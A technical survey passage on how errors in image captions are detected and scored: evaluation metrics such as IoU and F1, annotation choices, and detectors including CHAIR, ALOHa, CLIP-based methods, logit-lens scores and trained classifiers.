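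The same marks give a character-level precision of 22%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 36%. For any single comparison, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so IoU is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or both are 1. Counting words instead of characters gives an IoU of 1/3 and an F1 of 50%. The detector scores 0 if only identical spans count as correct.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) proposes Span Coverage F1, which counts a marked span as right if it lies entirely inside a span in the key. "Revealing several books" would still score zero, because it extends beyond "books", the span in the key. If the key had all three words and the detector marked only "books", Span Coverage F1 would be 100%, while IoU would still be 22%. This rule makes sense if the key shows a region that contains the error, but not if the key is supposed to give the exact words.

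Belikova and Rykov compared the measures on a set of text-only answers that several people had labelled. They treated one annotator's marks as the detector's output and everything the others had marked as the key. In 376 cases, that annotator's spans lay strictly inside the key's. Those marks scored 3.2% by exact match, 50.3% by IoU, 60.5% by character F1 and 100% by Span Coverage F1. A detector can exploit the containment rule by marking only one character in each span. When Belikova and Rykov tried this, Span Coverage F1 was still 100%, but character F1 was 5.7%.

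When a measure counts characters or tokens, long spans affect the score more than short ones. If the key contains a ten-word span and a one-word span, a detector that finds only the long one has a word-level recall of 91%. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* instead averages the fraction of each span that is covered, which would give a recall of 50%. It calculates precision the same way from the detector's spans, so partial overlap still gets partial credit. *ZINA* scores corrections by text similarity, so a replacement close to the one in the key gets some credit.

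### Which units count

Counting tokens instead of words can change a detector's score even when the flagged text is the same. Suppose that each of the 30 wrong words A finds is two tokens long, and that every other word is one token. Counted in tokens, A has 60 true positives, 30 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its F1 rises from 60% to 75%.

Researchers may also leave out function words such as "a", "the" and "on". If four of the ten words in each caption are function words, and none of these are wrong or flagged, leaving them out removes 400 true negatives. A's precision, recall and F1 stay the same, but its false positive rate rises from 3.1% to 5.4%. The F1 of flagging everything rises from 7.7% to 12.5%, and a random choice is right one time in six instead of one in ten.

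Some function words are wrong, and detectors tend to miss them. Nam and colleagues broke down their detector's results on Rich-HF, a dataset of prompts for image generators, the resulting pictures and people's labels of the words that don't match. F1 was 39.3% for nouns but 17.7% for prepositions. Leaving prepositions out would therefore make the detector look better, and the test would no longer cover errors such as "on" for "under". The detector did even worse on numbers, with an F1 of 13.2%. Half of the numbers it flagged were wrong, but it found only 7.6% of the wrong ones.

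### Pooled counts and averages

Researchers either pool the counts, adding up true positives, false positives and false negatives from all captions to calculate one score, or calculate a score for each caption and average the scores. Captions with many errors or many flags have more influence on a pooled score than on an average, which weights all captions equally.

If they average, they must also decide how to handle correct captions, where recall is 0/0 because there are no wrong words to find. They can leave these captions out, score them 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 otherwise, or always score them 0. The next table shows F1 under each choice in the 100-caption example, assuming each of A's and B's false alarms falls in a different correct caption.

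| F1, % | Pooled | Average, correct captions left out | Average, unflagged correct captions score 1 | Average, correct captions score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Detector B | 43.6 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 12.0 |
| Flagging every word | 7.7 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Flagging nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

A scores higher than B in three of the columns. But if unflagged correct captions score 1, B scores higher, and A only ties with a program that flags nothing. The averages also depend on which captions contain the false alarms. If A's 30 false alarms fell in the captions where it found the error, one in each, its three averages would be 50%, 80% and 20%, while its pooled score would still be 60%.

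*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent competition on hallucinated spans that has this problem. The organisers averaged IoU over items and gave a full score when neither the detector nor the key marked anything. Depending on the language, between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test items had no marked error. A program that flagged nothing should therefore score about the same as the official baseline, which averaged 18.5% on each of the competition's three measures according to *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a description of one of the entries. One of the organisers' baselines did flag nothing.

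The best average IoU in the competition was 51%, so credit for flagging nothing in error-free items could make up a substantial part of a good score. The entries flagged nothing in 30.7% to 46.0% of items, far more than the share without errors. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future tests score error-free items separately.

Averaging probably also explains an odd result from Gomes and colleagues on Rich-HF. As they relaxed the threshold, the false positive rate rose from 7.1% to 48.6%, but precision also rose, from 21.0% to 31.8%, although flagging more words usually lowers it. If these figures came from counts pooled across captions, every threshold would imply the same base rate (the share of words that are wrong), because the captions are the same. But the formula that links precision to the base rate gives 4.6% at the strictest threshold and 23% at the loosest. Gomes and colleagues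 probably averaged precision over captions and gave 0 to any caption in which the detector flagged nothing. A strict threshold leaves many such captions, which would lower the average.

The averaging method can also affect how much the choice of answer key appears to matter. When Belikova and Rykov replaced a key based on the majority of annotators with one that included everything any annotator had marked, the average IoU per item fell from 56.1% to 46.2%, but the pooled IoU rose only slightly, from 45.5% to 46.1%.

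### A check on published F1 scores

The average F1 across captions can be calculated either by averaging each caption's F1 or by taking the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall. Suppose a detector has 100% precision and 20% recall on one caption, and 20% precision and 100% recall on another. The first method gives 33%, because F1 is 33% on each caption. The second gives 60%, because mean precision and mean recall are both 60%.

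*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) compares these two formulas, both called "macro F1", for averages over classes, where the algebra is the same. It shows that their results can differ by as much as 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds the harmonic mean of averages harder to interpret, because it multiplies each class's precision by the recall of all the other classes.

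Readers can often tell from a table whether F1 was calculated from pooled counts or averaged over captions. An F1 calculated from pooled counts is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between them. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.43 for GPT-5.2, tested in 2026 on planted errors. The harmonic mean of 0.46 and 0.53 is 0.49, so they most likely averaged F1 over captions.

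There is also an upper limit that holds for either method. For any precision P and recall R that are not both zero,

(P + R)/2 − 2PR/(P + R) = (P − R)² / (2(P + R)).

The right-hand side can't be negative, so F1 can't exceed the plain average of precision and recall. This holds when P and R come from pooled counts, and also when they are averages over captions and F1 is their harmonic mean. If researchers instead calculate F1 for each caption, the limit holds for every caption. Averaging these inequalities shows that the mean F1 can't exceed the average of the mean precision and mean recall.

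The proof that F1 cannot exceed the midpoint between precision and recall assumes that all three are computed on the same captions and that correct captions are scored consistently. The limit could fail if a correct caption counted as 1 for F1 but 0 for precision and recall. When the assumptions hold, an F1 above the midpoint by more than rounding can explain points to a mistake in the table, such as swapped columns. Several rows of a comparison table in Gomes and colleagues' paper fail this check.

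## How can a detector score words without training on labelled errors?

Marking wrong words by hand is slow and the marks are often disputable, so many researchers have built detectors from models made for other purposes. An object detector can list the things in a picture, CLIP can measure how well a text fits the picture, and a captioning model gives every word a probability. None of these needs training on captions with marked errors.

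The cyclists caption from the FOIL study can show how each approach works. The caption reads "People riding bicycles down the road approaching a dog", but the picture shows them cycling towards a pigeon. The scores given for this caption are made up to show the arithmetic.

### Comparing the caption with known objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* to measure how often captioning models name objects that are not in the image. CHAIR covers 80 object classes from MS-COCO. To find which of these a caption mentions, it splits the caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example. A rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR then lists the objects in the image by combining the MS-COCO labels with the objects named in captions that people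 wrote for the same image. If the caption mentions an object that is not on this list, CHAIR counts it as hallucinated.

CHAIR extracts "person", "bicycle" and "dog" from the cyclists caption. It skips "road", which is not one of the 80 classes. If the image's list contains "person", "bicycle" and "bird", CHAIR flags "dog" as hallucinated, so the caption's hallucination rate per object is 1/3. CHAIR also has a rate per sentence, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. In 2018 this rate ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across captioning models on a standard MS-COCO test set.

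CHAIR flags correct words when the list for the image is incomplete. If a car is parked behind the cyclists but nobody labelled it or mentioned it in a caption, CHAIR will flag the word "car". A missing synonym can also cause this. If a picture contains an unlabelled dog, and the only person who mentioned it wrote "pooch", which isn't in the synonym list, CHAIR will flag "dog". If the caption being tested says "pooch", CHAIR skips the word, so it will miss the error if there is no dog.

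Listing an image's objects from both its labels and its human captions reduces false alarms. MS-COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people call both "table". The captions add the coffee tables, and the labels add objects that people didn't mention. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced higher hallucination rates, and that most of the extra hallucinations were false alarms.

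The synonym list is also so broad that CHAIR misses errors. It lists "father" as a synonym of "person", so CHAIR counted "father" as correct in a caption for a picture that showed only children.

That example comes from the ALOHa study, in which Petryk and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a language model. They had GPT-3.5 list the objects and their attributes ("white shirt") in both the caption and the human reference captions. They then added two things to the reference list: the objects that DETR, an object detector, found in the image, and each noun from the reference captions without its attributes. A caption can therefore say "shirt" when a reference says "white shirt", but it loses points for "purple shirt".

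Another model then turns each object's name into a vector. ALOHa pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects, one to one, to make the pairs' total similarity as high as possible. An object's score is its similarity to its partner. In the cyclists caption, "person", "bicycle" and "road" would have exact matches and score 1, while "dog" might be paired with "pigeon" and score 0.4. To allow for hedged captions, ALOHa ignores objects described as "possibly" there, and for "a fork or knife" it counts only the better match.

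A graded score can treat "wolf" as a smaller error than "potato" when the picture shows a dog. But ALOHa compares words with other words, and things with similar names can look different. In one example, it gave "electric guitar" a high score because a reference mentioned a guitar, though the guitar in the picture was acoustic.

Incomplete references still cause errors. ALOHa gave "cloudy sky" a score of 0.45 for a picture that did show a cloudy sky. The language model also makes mistakes, and about 3% of the objects it listed were not in the text. It turned "sunny day" into the object "sun", which then scored 0.36. It also listed a "dining table" that was not in the references, so a hallucinated "round wooden table" scored 0.74.

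CHAIR and ALOHa are of little use for a photograph that nobody has described. ALOHa can use DETR's detections alone, but Petryk and colleagues say it then does worse than CLIPScore at judging captions.

### Hiding words from CLIP

CLIP needs only an image and a caption to measure how similar they are. If "dog" doesn't fit the picture, hiding that word should raise the similarity. Gomes and colleagues built their detector on this idea, but they hide random groups of words rather than one word at a time. To hide words without deleting them, they change the attention mask of CLIP's text network so that those words don't contribute to the caption's vector. They also make several versions of the image, each with random patches hidden, so that the result depends less on any one patch.

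For each group of hidden words t, the detector calculates the average change in CLIPScore over the I versions of the image:

vₜ = (1/I) Σᵢ [CLIPScore(caption with group t hidden, image i) − CLIPScore(full caption, image i)].

A positive vₜ means that the caption fits better without these words. The detector then gives each word j the average change over all the groups that included it:

V[j] = (sum of vₜ over the groups that include word j) / (number of those groups).

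Suppose the full cyclists caption has an average CLIPScore of 0.60, and the detector tries four groups.

| Hidden words | CLIPScore | Change |
|---|---|---|
| dog, road | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| dog, riding | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| bicycles, road | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| people, approaching | 0.56 | −0.04 |

"Dog" gets the highest average, +0.05. "Road" gets −0.04, because the score fell more when it was hidden with "bicycles" than it rose when it was hidden with "dog". "Riding" gets +0.04, almost as high as "dog", but only because the one group that hid it also hid "dog". If a fifth group hid "riding" and "people" and the score fell by 0.10, the average for "riding" would drop to −0.03. The method therefore needs enough groups to separate a wrong word from the correct words hidden with it.

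The last step turns V[j] into an error score between 0 and 1:

f[j] = 1 / (1 + e^(−V[j])).

This gives "dog" 0.512 and "bicycles" 0.465. The step keeps the scores within fixed limits, which makes it easier to set a threshold with statistical guarantees. It does not make the detector more accurate, because the words keep the same ranking.

The detector hides only nouns, proper nouns, numbers, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the cyclists caption, it never hides "down", so it could not flag that word if the people were cycling across the road. The method also fails on very short captions, such as a single noun, because hiding that word leaves nothing to compare.

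Quirks in CLIP's scores can cause errors in any method of this kind. Nam and colleagues suspect that longer captions tend to get higher CLIPScores whether or not they are correct. If so, hiding a wrong word would tend to raise the score by removing an error and lower it by removing content.

### Using a captioner's own confidence

A captioning model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2024), Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues used these probabilities to check captions. They gave a model called OFA an image and a finished caption, which can come from any source, and read off the probability of each token given the image and the tokens before it. For the cyclists caption, the confidence in "dog" is the probability the model gives "dog" after "People riding bicycles down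 the road approaching a". OFA had learned to write captions from human-written ones, with no examples of errors.

This probability measures how expected a word is, which can differ from whether it is true. Shown the real picture, a model might give "bird" a probability of 0.5 and "pigeon" only 0.05, because people usually write "bird". "Pigeon" would then look doubtful although it is correct.

One test in the study avoids this difficulty by scoring the same verb against two images, so it doesn't matter whether the verb is common or rare. It uses about 6,500 examples from SVO-Probes, a dataset in which each caption comes with two images that differ in one respect, such as a person swimming and a person walking in water. Petryk and colleagues chose the image for which the model gave the verb higher confidence. With the largest version of OFA, this choice was right 89.5% of the time, compared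 with 81.2% when they used the model's score for how well the whole caption matched the image. But to locate an error in a single caption, a detector has to compare different words, and a rare correct word can easily score below a common wrong one.

The method did less well on Winoground, which pairs captions that use the same words in a different order, such as a mug in grass and grass in a mug. With confidence averaged over all tokens, the large model chose the right image for both captions in 27.0% of cases. That is much better than the 10.3% it got with the whole-caption score, but only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing.

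Token confidence can also help choose between captions. The researchers had OFA generate 25 candidates per image and rejected those with a low-confidence object word. This reduced the share of final captions with a hallucinated object, as measured by CHAIR, from 2.79% to 1.81%.

They also trained a small network to estimate confidence, using human captions instead of labelled errors. If the model continues "a dog" with "standing", but the human captions that begin the same way continue with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", then "standing" counts as wrong. The network reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object slightly further, to 1.74%. However, this training treats a true word as an error if none of the human captions used it at that point. For some pictures, the network led the system to reject captions that mentioned a real table the annotators had overlooked. CHAIR would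 also have counted those tables as hallucinations, so part of the measured improvement may come from removing correct words.

### Following the gradients

Hiding words requires running CLIP again for every group. CLIP4DM, a method by Nam and colleagues, scores all the words at once by examining how CLIP computed its similarity score.

CLIP's text network has a series of layers, each with several attention heads. Every head has an attention map, a table of numbers showing how much each token draws on each of the others. CLIP takes the caption's vector from a marker at the end of the text, so the relevant row is the marker's, which shows how much it draws on tokens such as "dog" and "bicycles".

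The gradient of the similarity score with respect to an entry in the table is the rate at which the score would change if that entry rose slightly. CLIP4DM multiplies each entry by its gradient:

R = ∇A ⊙ A,

where A is the attention map, ∇A contains the gradients and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A positive result means that this use of the word raised the similarity between caption and image, and a negative result means that it lowered it.

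Generic Attention-model Explainability (2021), the method that Nam and colleagues adapted, replaces every negative product of attention and gradient with zero. That makes sense for finding words that support the model's output, but it discards evidence that a word doesn't fit. Suppose one head gives "dog" an attention of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.003, and another gives it 0.1 with a gradient of +0.002. The products are −0.0006 and +0.0002, which average −0.0002. Replacing the negative product with zero changes the average to +0.0001, so "dog" seems to support the match.

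The older method also combines layers by multiplying their maps. This works poorly once negative values are allowed, because two negatives multiply to a positive. CLIP4DM instead averages the maps over the heads and the last three layers. It then averages the scores of each word's tokens and flags the word if the result is below a cut-off, usually −0.00005. With a score of −0.0002, "dog" would be flagged.

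Tests on nocaps-FOIL, a newer set of captions with planted errors, support these choices. With the larger of the two main CLIP models in the study, the full method had a location accuracy of 71.6%. Using the gradients without multiplying them by attention gave only 42.3%. Hiding one word at a time gave 56.6% and was about ten times slower. Keeping only the negative contributions gave about 70%, so most of the benefit comes from them.

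CLIP4DM uses some labelled errors, though not to train CLIP. Nam and colleagues used the Rich-HF development set and part of FOIL's training set to help choose CLIP4DM's settings, such as the number of layers. Gomes and colleagues also used labelled captions to set their threshold.

### Results on FOIL and nocaps-FOIL

FOIL's errors are all names of MS-COCO objects, which favours any method built around those names. For the ALOHa study, Petryk and colleagues therefore made nocaps-FOIL from images that show a much wider range of objects. They looked for a word in each caption that matched one of 600 object classes and replaced it with the name of a related class. The most similar class was often a synonym, which would have left the caption true, so they used the tenth most similar instead. After removing ungrammatical captions, they had 2,500 images, each with a correct caption and an altered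 one.

The table shows location accuracy, the share of faulty captions in which the detector identified a wrong word. The results are from 2024, except those for the word-hiding method, which are from 2025.

| Location accuracy, % | FOIL | nocaps-FOIL |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0 | 14.4 |
| ALOHa | 40.0 | 45.2 |
| Hiding words, smaller CLIP | 40.2 | 54.9 |
| Hiding words, larger CLIP | 51.4 | 60.3 |
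| CLIP4DM, smaller CLIP | 73.2 | 60.3 |
| CLIP4DM, larger CLIP | 83.6 | 71.6 |

CHAIR's score falls from 79.0% on FOIL to 14.4% on nocaps-FOIL because of its limited vocabulary. In FOIL, the wrong word always names an MS-COCO object that is missing from the image's labels, which is what CHAIR detects. In nocaps-FOIL, the wrong word may be "limousine" or "waffle", and CHAIR cannot flag a word that isn't in its synonym list. CHAIR scored only 13.5% even on the part of nocaps-FOIL whose images contain MS-COCO objects, probably because the replacement words could still come from any of the 600 classes.

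ALOHa has no fixed list, so the change of vocabulary doesn't harm its performance. Its low score on FOIL may partly reflect the way it measures errors. FOIL replaces words with similar ones, and ALOHa gives a wrong word a better score the more it resembles the right one. ALOHa's overall score of 45.2% on nocaps-FOIL may be unreliable, because it is lower than the scores for all three parts of the dataset (47.4%, 47.3% and 48.8%), which is impossible if they all come from the same captions and the same run.

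The comparison between hiding words and CLIP4DM is not quite fair. Nam and colleagues had CLIP4DM select a word in every caption, whereas Gomes and colleagues' detector flagged nothing if no word reached its threshold. With a much looser threshold, the score of Gomes and colleagues' smaller model on FOIL rose from 40.2% to 48.8%, still far below CLIP4DM's 73.2%, so the threshold explains only part of the gap. The two studies also used different versions of CLIP.

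The choice of CLIP model matters a good deal. Nam and colleagues tried two models that had the same architecture and the same accuracy at classifying photographs but were trained on different collections of images and texts. On nocaps-FOIL, one located 65.3% of the errors and the other 72.8%. The largest model they tried located 70.6%, so a larger model was not always better.

CLIP4DM does best on errors about prominent objects. On the Rich-HF prompts, its F1 was 25.8% for adjectives, well below its score for nouns but above its score for numbers. It tends to miss small objects, such as glasses or a hat, and things in the background, such as a wooden floor. It processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, so it can't check the end of a long caption.

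CLIP4DM picked the full stop when it had to name a word in a correct caption. This is expected, because the method chooses the word with the lowest score. If every real word improves the match a little, the lowest score goes to something that contributes almost nothing, such as a full stop. A cut-off prevents many of these false alarms, because a contribution near zero is not negative enough to be flagged.

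The detector may flag very little in a caption that is almost entirely wrong. Nam and colleagues found that when the overall similarity is very low, the negative contributions are spread over many tokens, and few words fall below the cut-off.

The method also inherits CLIP's difficulty with relations and word order. Knowing which words lower the similarity helps little if CLIP gives nearly the same score to two captions that differ only in word order. To judge whole captions, Nam and colleagues combined the scores of the flagged words with the overall similarity. They tested the result on SugarCrepe, where the task is to tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The combined score was more accurate than CLIPScore when the altered caption had an extra object (88.9% against 78.3%), but less accurate when it had a different relation (59.9% against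 65.2%) or two swapped attributes (58.3% against 62.3%).

### Looking inside the captioner

Since 2024, much of the work on detectors that need no labelled errors has moved from CLIP to the captioning model itself. A modern vision-language model turns an image into a few hundred vectors, one for each patch, and processes them together with the text. If the model writes "dog", a detector can check whether anything in the model's internal representation of the image corresponds to a dog.

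One way to score words without labelled errors is the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the model into probabilities for words, as if the model were about to produce its next token. Applied to an image patch, it shows which words the model associates with that part of the picture. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) takes the highest probability that an object's name gets from any patch at any layer, and calls this the internal confidence. For the cyclists caption, "bicycle" should get a high probability from the patches that show bicycles, while "dog" should get a low probability from every patch.

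*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a score called SVAR, which is based on how much attention the model gives to the image when it generates an object's name. The study compared 4,397 real object tokens with 1,842 hallucinated ones, all from captions that LLaVA-1.5 generated for 2,000 images.

Both signals can mislead. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, show a birthday party for which a model mentioned a "dining table" that wasn't there. A table suits the scene, so a score based on the scene as a whole accepts it. For a picture of a motorcycle, a model mentioned a "handbag", probably because the leather seat looks like one. A score based on the best-matching patches accepts the handbag, although it doesn't suit the scene. GLSim therefore combines the two:

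score = w × (similarity to the whole scene) + (1 − w) × (similarity to the best patches).

For the first term, it compares the object's vector with that of the last token in the user's instruction, which summarises the image and the request. For the second, it uses the logit lens to find the patches most closely associated with the word, 32 out of 576 in LLaVA-1.5, and averages their similarity to the object's vector. A weight w of about 0.6 worked best.

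The instruction can also help detect hallucinated objects. In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the tokens of an instruction such as "Please describe the image in detail". These tokens come after the image, so their vectors contain information about it. The probabilities computed from them were higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones, and separated the two better than those from the image patches. Their score, InsLen, combines this signal with the similarity to the best patches.

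Lai and colleagues compared the methods on captions for MS-COCO images. The table gives each method's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a hallucinated object as more suspect than a real one.

| AUROC, % | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Internal confidence | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| SVAR | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| GLSim | 83.2 | 73.3 |
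| InsLen | 86.9 | 81.0 |

A captioner's confidence in its words is thus a weak guide to which ones are wrong, not far above the 50% that an uninformative score would get. Park and Li attribute this to token probabilities depending more on whether text is fluent than on whether it is true. After "a birthday cake on a", for example, a captioner gives "table" a high probability whatever the picture shows.

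Even an area under the ROC curve of 81.0% leaves many false alarms, because only 10.7% of the objects that Qwen3-VL named were hallucinated. If the scores of real and hallucinated objects followed two normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half the hallucinated objects would also flag about 11% of the real ones, and only about 36% of the flags would be right. Both studies also report areas under the precision-recall curve above 90%, but Park and Li count real objects as the positive class. If Lai and colleagues do the same, an uninformative score would already reach about 89% on Qwen3-VL.

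The remaining errors may also become harder to detect as captioners improve. The original LLaVA had a hallucination rate of 22.3%, compared with 6.7% for a version trained to hallucinate less. On that version's captions, GLSim's AUROC was only 72.4%, and InsLen's was 80.1%.

These tests still depend on CHAIR's method for labelling errors. Both studies label an object word as hallucinated if it matches none of the image's annotated objects or their synonyms. When a captioner correctly names something that the annotators overlooked, the word is labelled as an error, and a detector that accepts it loses points. The detectors also score only the object words that this matching finds, so the results don't show how well they detect errors in other words.

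*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) removes the need for a list of object words. It treats a token as an object if the model pays enough attention to the image while producing it, then uses the logit lens to check whether the image evidence supports the word. It does this as the model writes, so it can flag a word before the caption is finished.

These methods need access to the captioner's internal vectors, which companies with closed models do not provide. They add little running time. For example, InsLen added about 0.6 seconds to the 19.6 seconds that Qwen3-VL took to write a description.

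There is less evidence for errors other than invented objects. Lai and colleagues tested InsLen on questions about colours, materials and positions from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Its AUROC was 77.7% on Qwen3-VL's answers but only 62.3% on LLaVA-1.5's. A short answer about a few plain shapes is much easier to check than a colour or a position in the middle of a long caption.

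## How do trained detectors and general vision-language models mark wrong words?

If somebody has marked the wrong words in enough captions, a detector can learn from the marks. The usual recipe represents each token i by a vector hᵢ, a list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. A classifier then turns the vector into a probability that the token is wrong:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·hᵢ + b))).

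Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the sum, over all tokens, of

−[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 for a wrong token and 0 for a correct one. In the cyclists caption, giving "dog" a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to this sum, while giving it 0.1 adds 2.3. Many detectors use a small neural network instead of a single weighted sum. Since most tokens are correct, the classifier may give even wrong ones a probability below 0.5, so researchers often choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled captions.

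A detector with access to the captioner can use its hidden states, the vectors the captioner computed while writing each token. These may show whether the image influenced the word. A detector that uses only the finished caption and the image works on captions from any source, including people, but it has to process the image itself. A compromise is to run the caption and image through a different, open vision-language model and classify that model's hidden states, as some entries to the SHROOM-Visions competition did. The competing systems had only the image, the prompt and the response, according to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026).

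### Labels made by people

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, built the Rich-HF dataset from about 18,000 generated images and their prompts. Annotators clicked on the prompt words that the image failed to show. They clicked on the noun if an object was missing, and on the word for a colour, action, number or position if that was wrong. Under these rules, if the prompt is "A man rides a horse" and the picture shows a man cycling past a horse, the annotator should mark "rides", because the horse is there but the action isn't.

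Three people labelled each pair, and Liang and colleagues merged their labels by majority vote on each word, so a word that only one person marked counts as correct. This can change the answer key a lot. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that in the SHROOM-Visions data, which also has three annotators per item, 80–86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one annotator. A majority vote would have erased those marks, but the competition kept them with a lower probability.

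The model that Liang and colleagues trained on Rich-HF encodes the image and the prompt together, so that each can affect how the model represents the other. A decoder then repeats the prompt and adds a suffix to every misaligned token. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the cat is black, the suffix should appear on "yellow".

The model, which has two designs, also predicts two maps of faulty image regions and four quality scores. The multi-head design uses a separate output network for each map and score. The augmented-prompt design uses one network for both maps and another for all four scores, and puts the name of the wanted output before the prompt. The two designs mark words about equally well, with 62.9% precision and 33.0% recall for the multi-head design and 61.3% precision and 34.1% recall for the augmented-prompt design. Both missed about two-thirds of the words that people had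 marked.

In one published example, the prompt is "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse". The annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and the model marked all of these except "watering". Another prompt asks for a photograph of a cat "shot on Leica M6". Both the annotators and the model marked "Leica" and "M6", though a picture rarely shows which camera took it. A trained detector learns its annotators' conventions for marking words as well as what they observe in the images.

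### Labels made by planting errors

Liang and colleagues' 27 annotators worked for about 3,000 hours, including time spent on scores and image regions. Park and colleagues avoided most of this work in HalLoc by inserting the errors themselves. Of HalLoc's 155,953 samples, 39,237 are captions and the rest are short answers and single sentences.

To create each error, Park and colleagues started with a question about an image, such as what a shelf is made of, and found a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4 chose many of these answers from candidates modelled on typical mistakes, such as calling a shelf a "glass shelf" because the picture has a glass window. Other answers were wrong options from an existing question set or mistakes by two vision-language models. Park and colleagues used a model's mistake only if three other models agreed that the image didn't support it.

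GPT-4 then looked for an answer to the same question in a correct text about the image. If it found one, it substituted the wrong answer. Otherwise it wrote a new phrase or sentence containing the error. It checked the result and made up to three attempts. Crowd workers reviewed 100 samples from each part of the dataset and judged 91% of the inserted errors to be real errors, so a detector trained on HalLoc also learns from some correct words labelled as errors.

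HalLoc has four error types, each with its own labelling rule:

- For an object error, only the noun counts as wrong.
- For an attribute error, both the property and the object count as wrong.
- For a relationship error, both objects and the relation count as wrong.
- For a scene error, only the word for the place, weather or setting counts as wrong.

These rules often label more words than the smallest correction would change. If a caption says "man holding an apple" and the man isn't holding it, HalLoc labels "man", "holding" and "apple" as wrong. A detector that learns this rule will raise false alarms on "man" and "apple" in a test that counts only "holding" as wrong.

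Park and colleagues trained a family of detectors called HalLocalizer on this data. Each uses VisualBERT, a small model that processes text and image features together, followed by four classifiers, one per error type. Depending on the design, VisualBERT receives either the text itself or the final hidden states of a larger vision-language model, such as InternVL. The table shows their 2025 results on captions.

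| Error type | Text and image: precision | Text and image: recall | InternVL states: precision | InternVL states: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 66% | 70% | 56% | 60% |
| Attribute | 67% | 60% | 42% | 34% |
| Relationship | 71% | 71% | 52% | 41% |
| Scene | 85% | 69% | 26% | 25% |

These scores are far above the F1 of 2% or less that flagging every word would achieve for each type. Surprisingly, the simpler design did better on all four types. Park and colleagues suggest that hidden states may become less reliable as texts get longer, but they leave the question open. Another possible reason is that InternVL didn't write these captions, so its hidden states come from reading errors instead of making them. GPT-4's insertions may also leave traces in the wording that help a detector that reads the text directly.

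HalLocalizer's highest overall score was an F1 of 95% for all error types together, which the version with InternVL states achieved on the short answers. A program that flagged every word would also score 95%, because 91% of the words in those answers are wrong. On captions, where about 5% of the words are wrong, HalLocalizer's text version had a precision of 72% and a recall of 71%. A detector based on LLaVA's token probabilities had a precision of 12% and a recall of 30%.

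Park and colleagues also blurred the true objects in the images to see how HalLocalizer responded to poor visual evidence. The average probability of error it assigned rose from 19.7% to 20.8% under the strongest blur. They interpret this as a suitably gradual response. The small rise could also mean that the detector relies mostly on the text, although people and models can often recognise a blurred object.

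### Classifiers that read the captioner

*MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) is a detector built from numbers that a captioner already produces. It uses 42 numbers for each object word. Two are the word's relative position in the caption and the number of times the caption mentions the object. Another 32 measure how much each of the captioner's attention heads drew on the image. The last eight describe the captioner's confidence, such as the word's probability and how evenly the captioner spread its probability over other words.

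MetaToken's classifier uses either logistic regression, with the formula at the start of this section, or gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Fieback and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of four captioners, using captions for 5,000 MS-COCO images and 5,000 street scenes. They took their labels from CHAIR, so MetaToken classifies only object words. They trained on 80% of the captions and tested on the rest.

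On LLaVA's captions for MS-COCO, gradient boosting had an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 70.7% for a classifier that used only the word's probability. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, was 72.6%, compared with 36.6% for the probability-only classifier. The statistics take about 0.07 seconds per image to compute, and the classification takes almost no time.

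The share of flags that are correct depends on how often the captioner is wrong. MetaToken's AUROC was nearly the same for InstructBLIP (89.9%) and mPLUG-Owl (88.9%), but InstructBLIP hallucinated 10.4% of the objects it named, compared with 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the hallucinated objects, 37.0% of the flags were correct for InstructBLIP and 64.8% for mPLUG-Owl.

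Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, tested whether errors can be detected from how the image changes the captioner's hidden states. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 2,000 images, then ran each caption through the model again without the image. This gave each token two hidden states, h₁ with the image and h₂ without it. If the image strongly influenced a word, the difference h₁ − h₂ should be large. They trained a small neural network to classify the tokens from h₁, h₂ or the difference.

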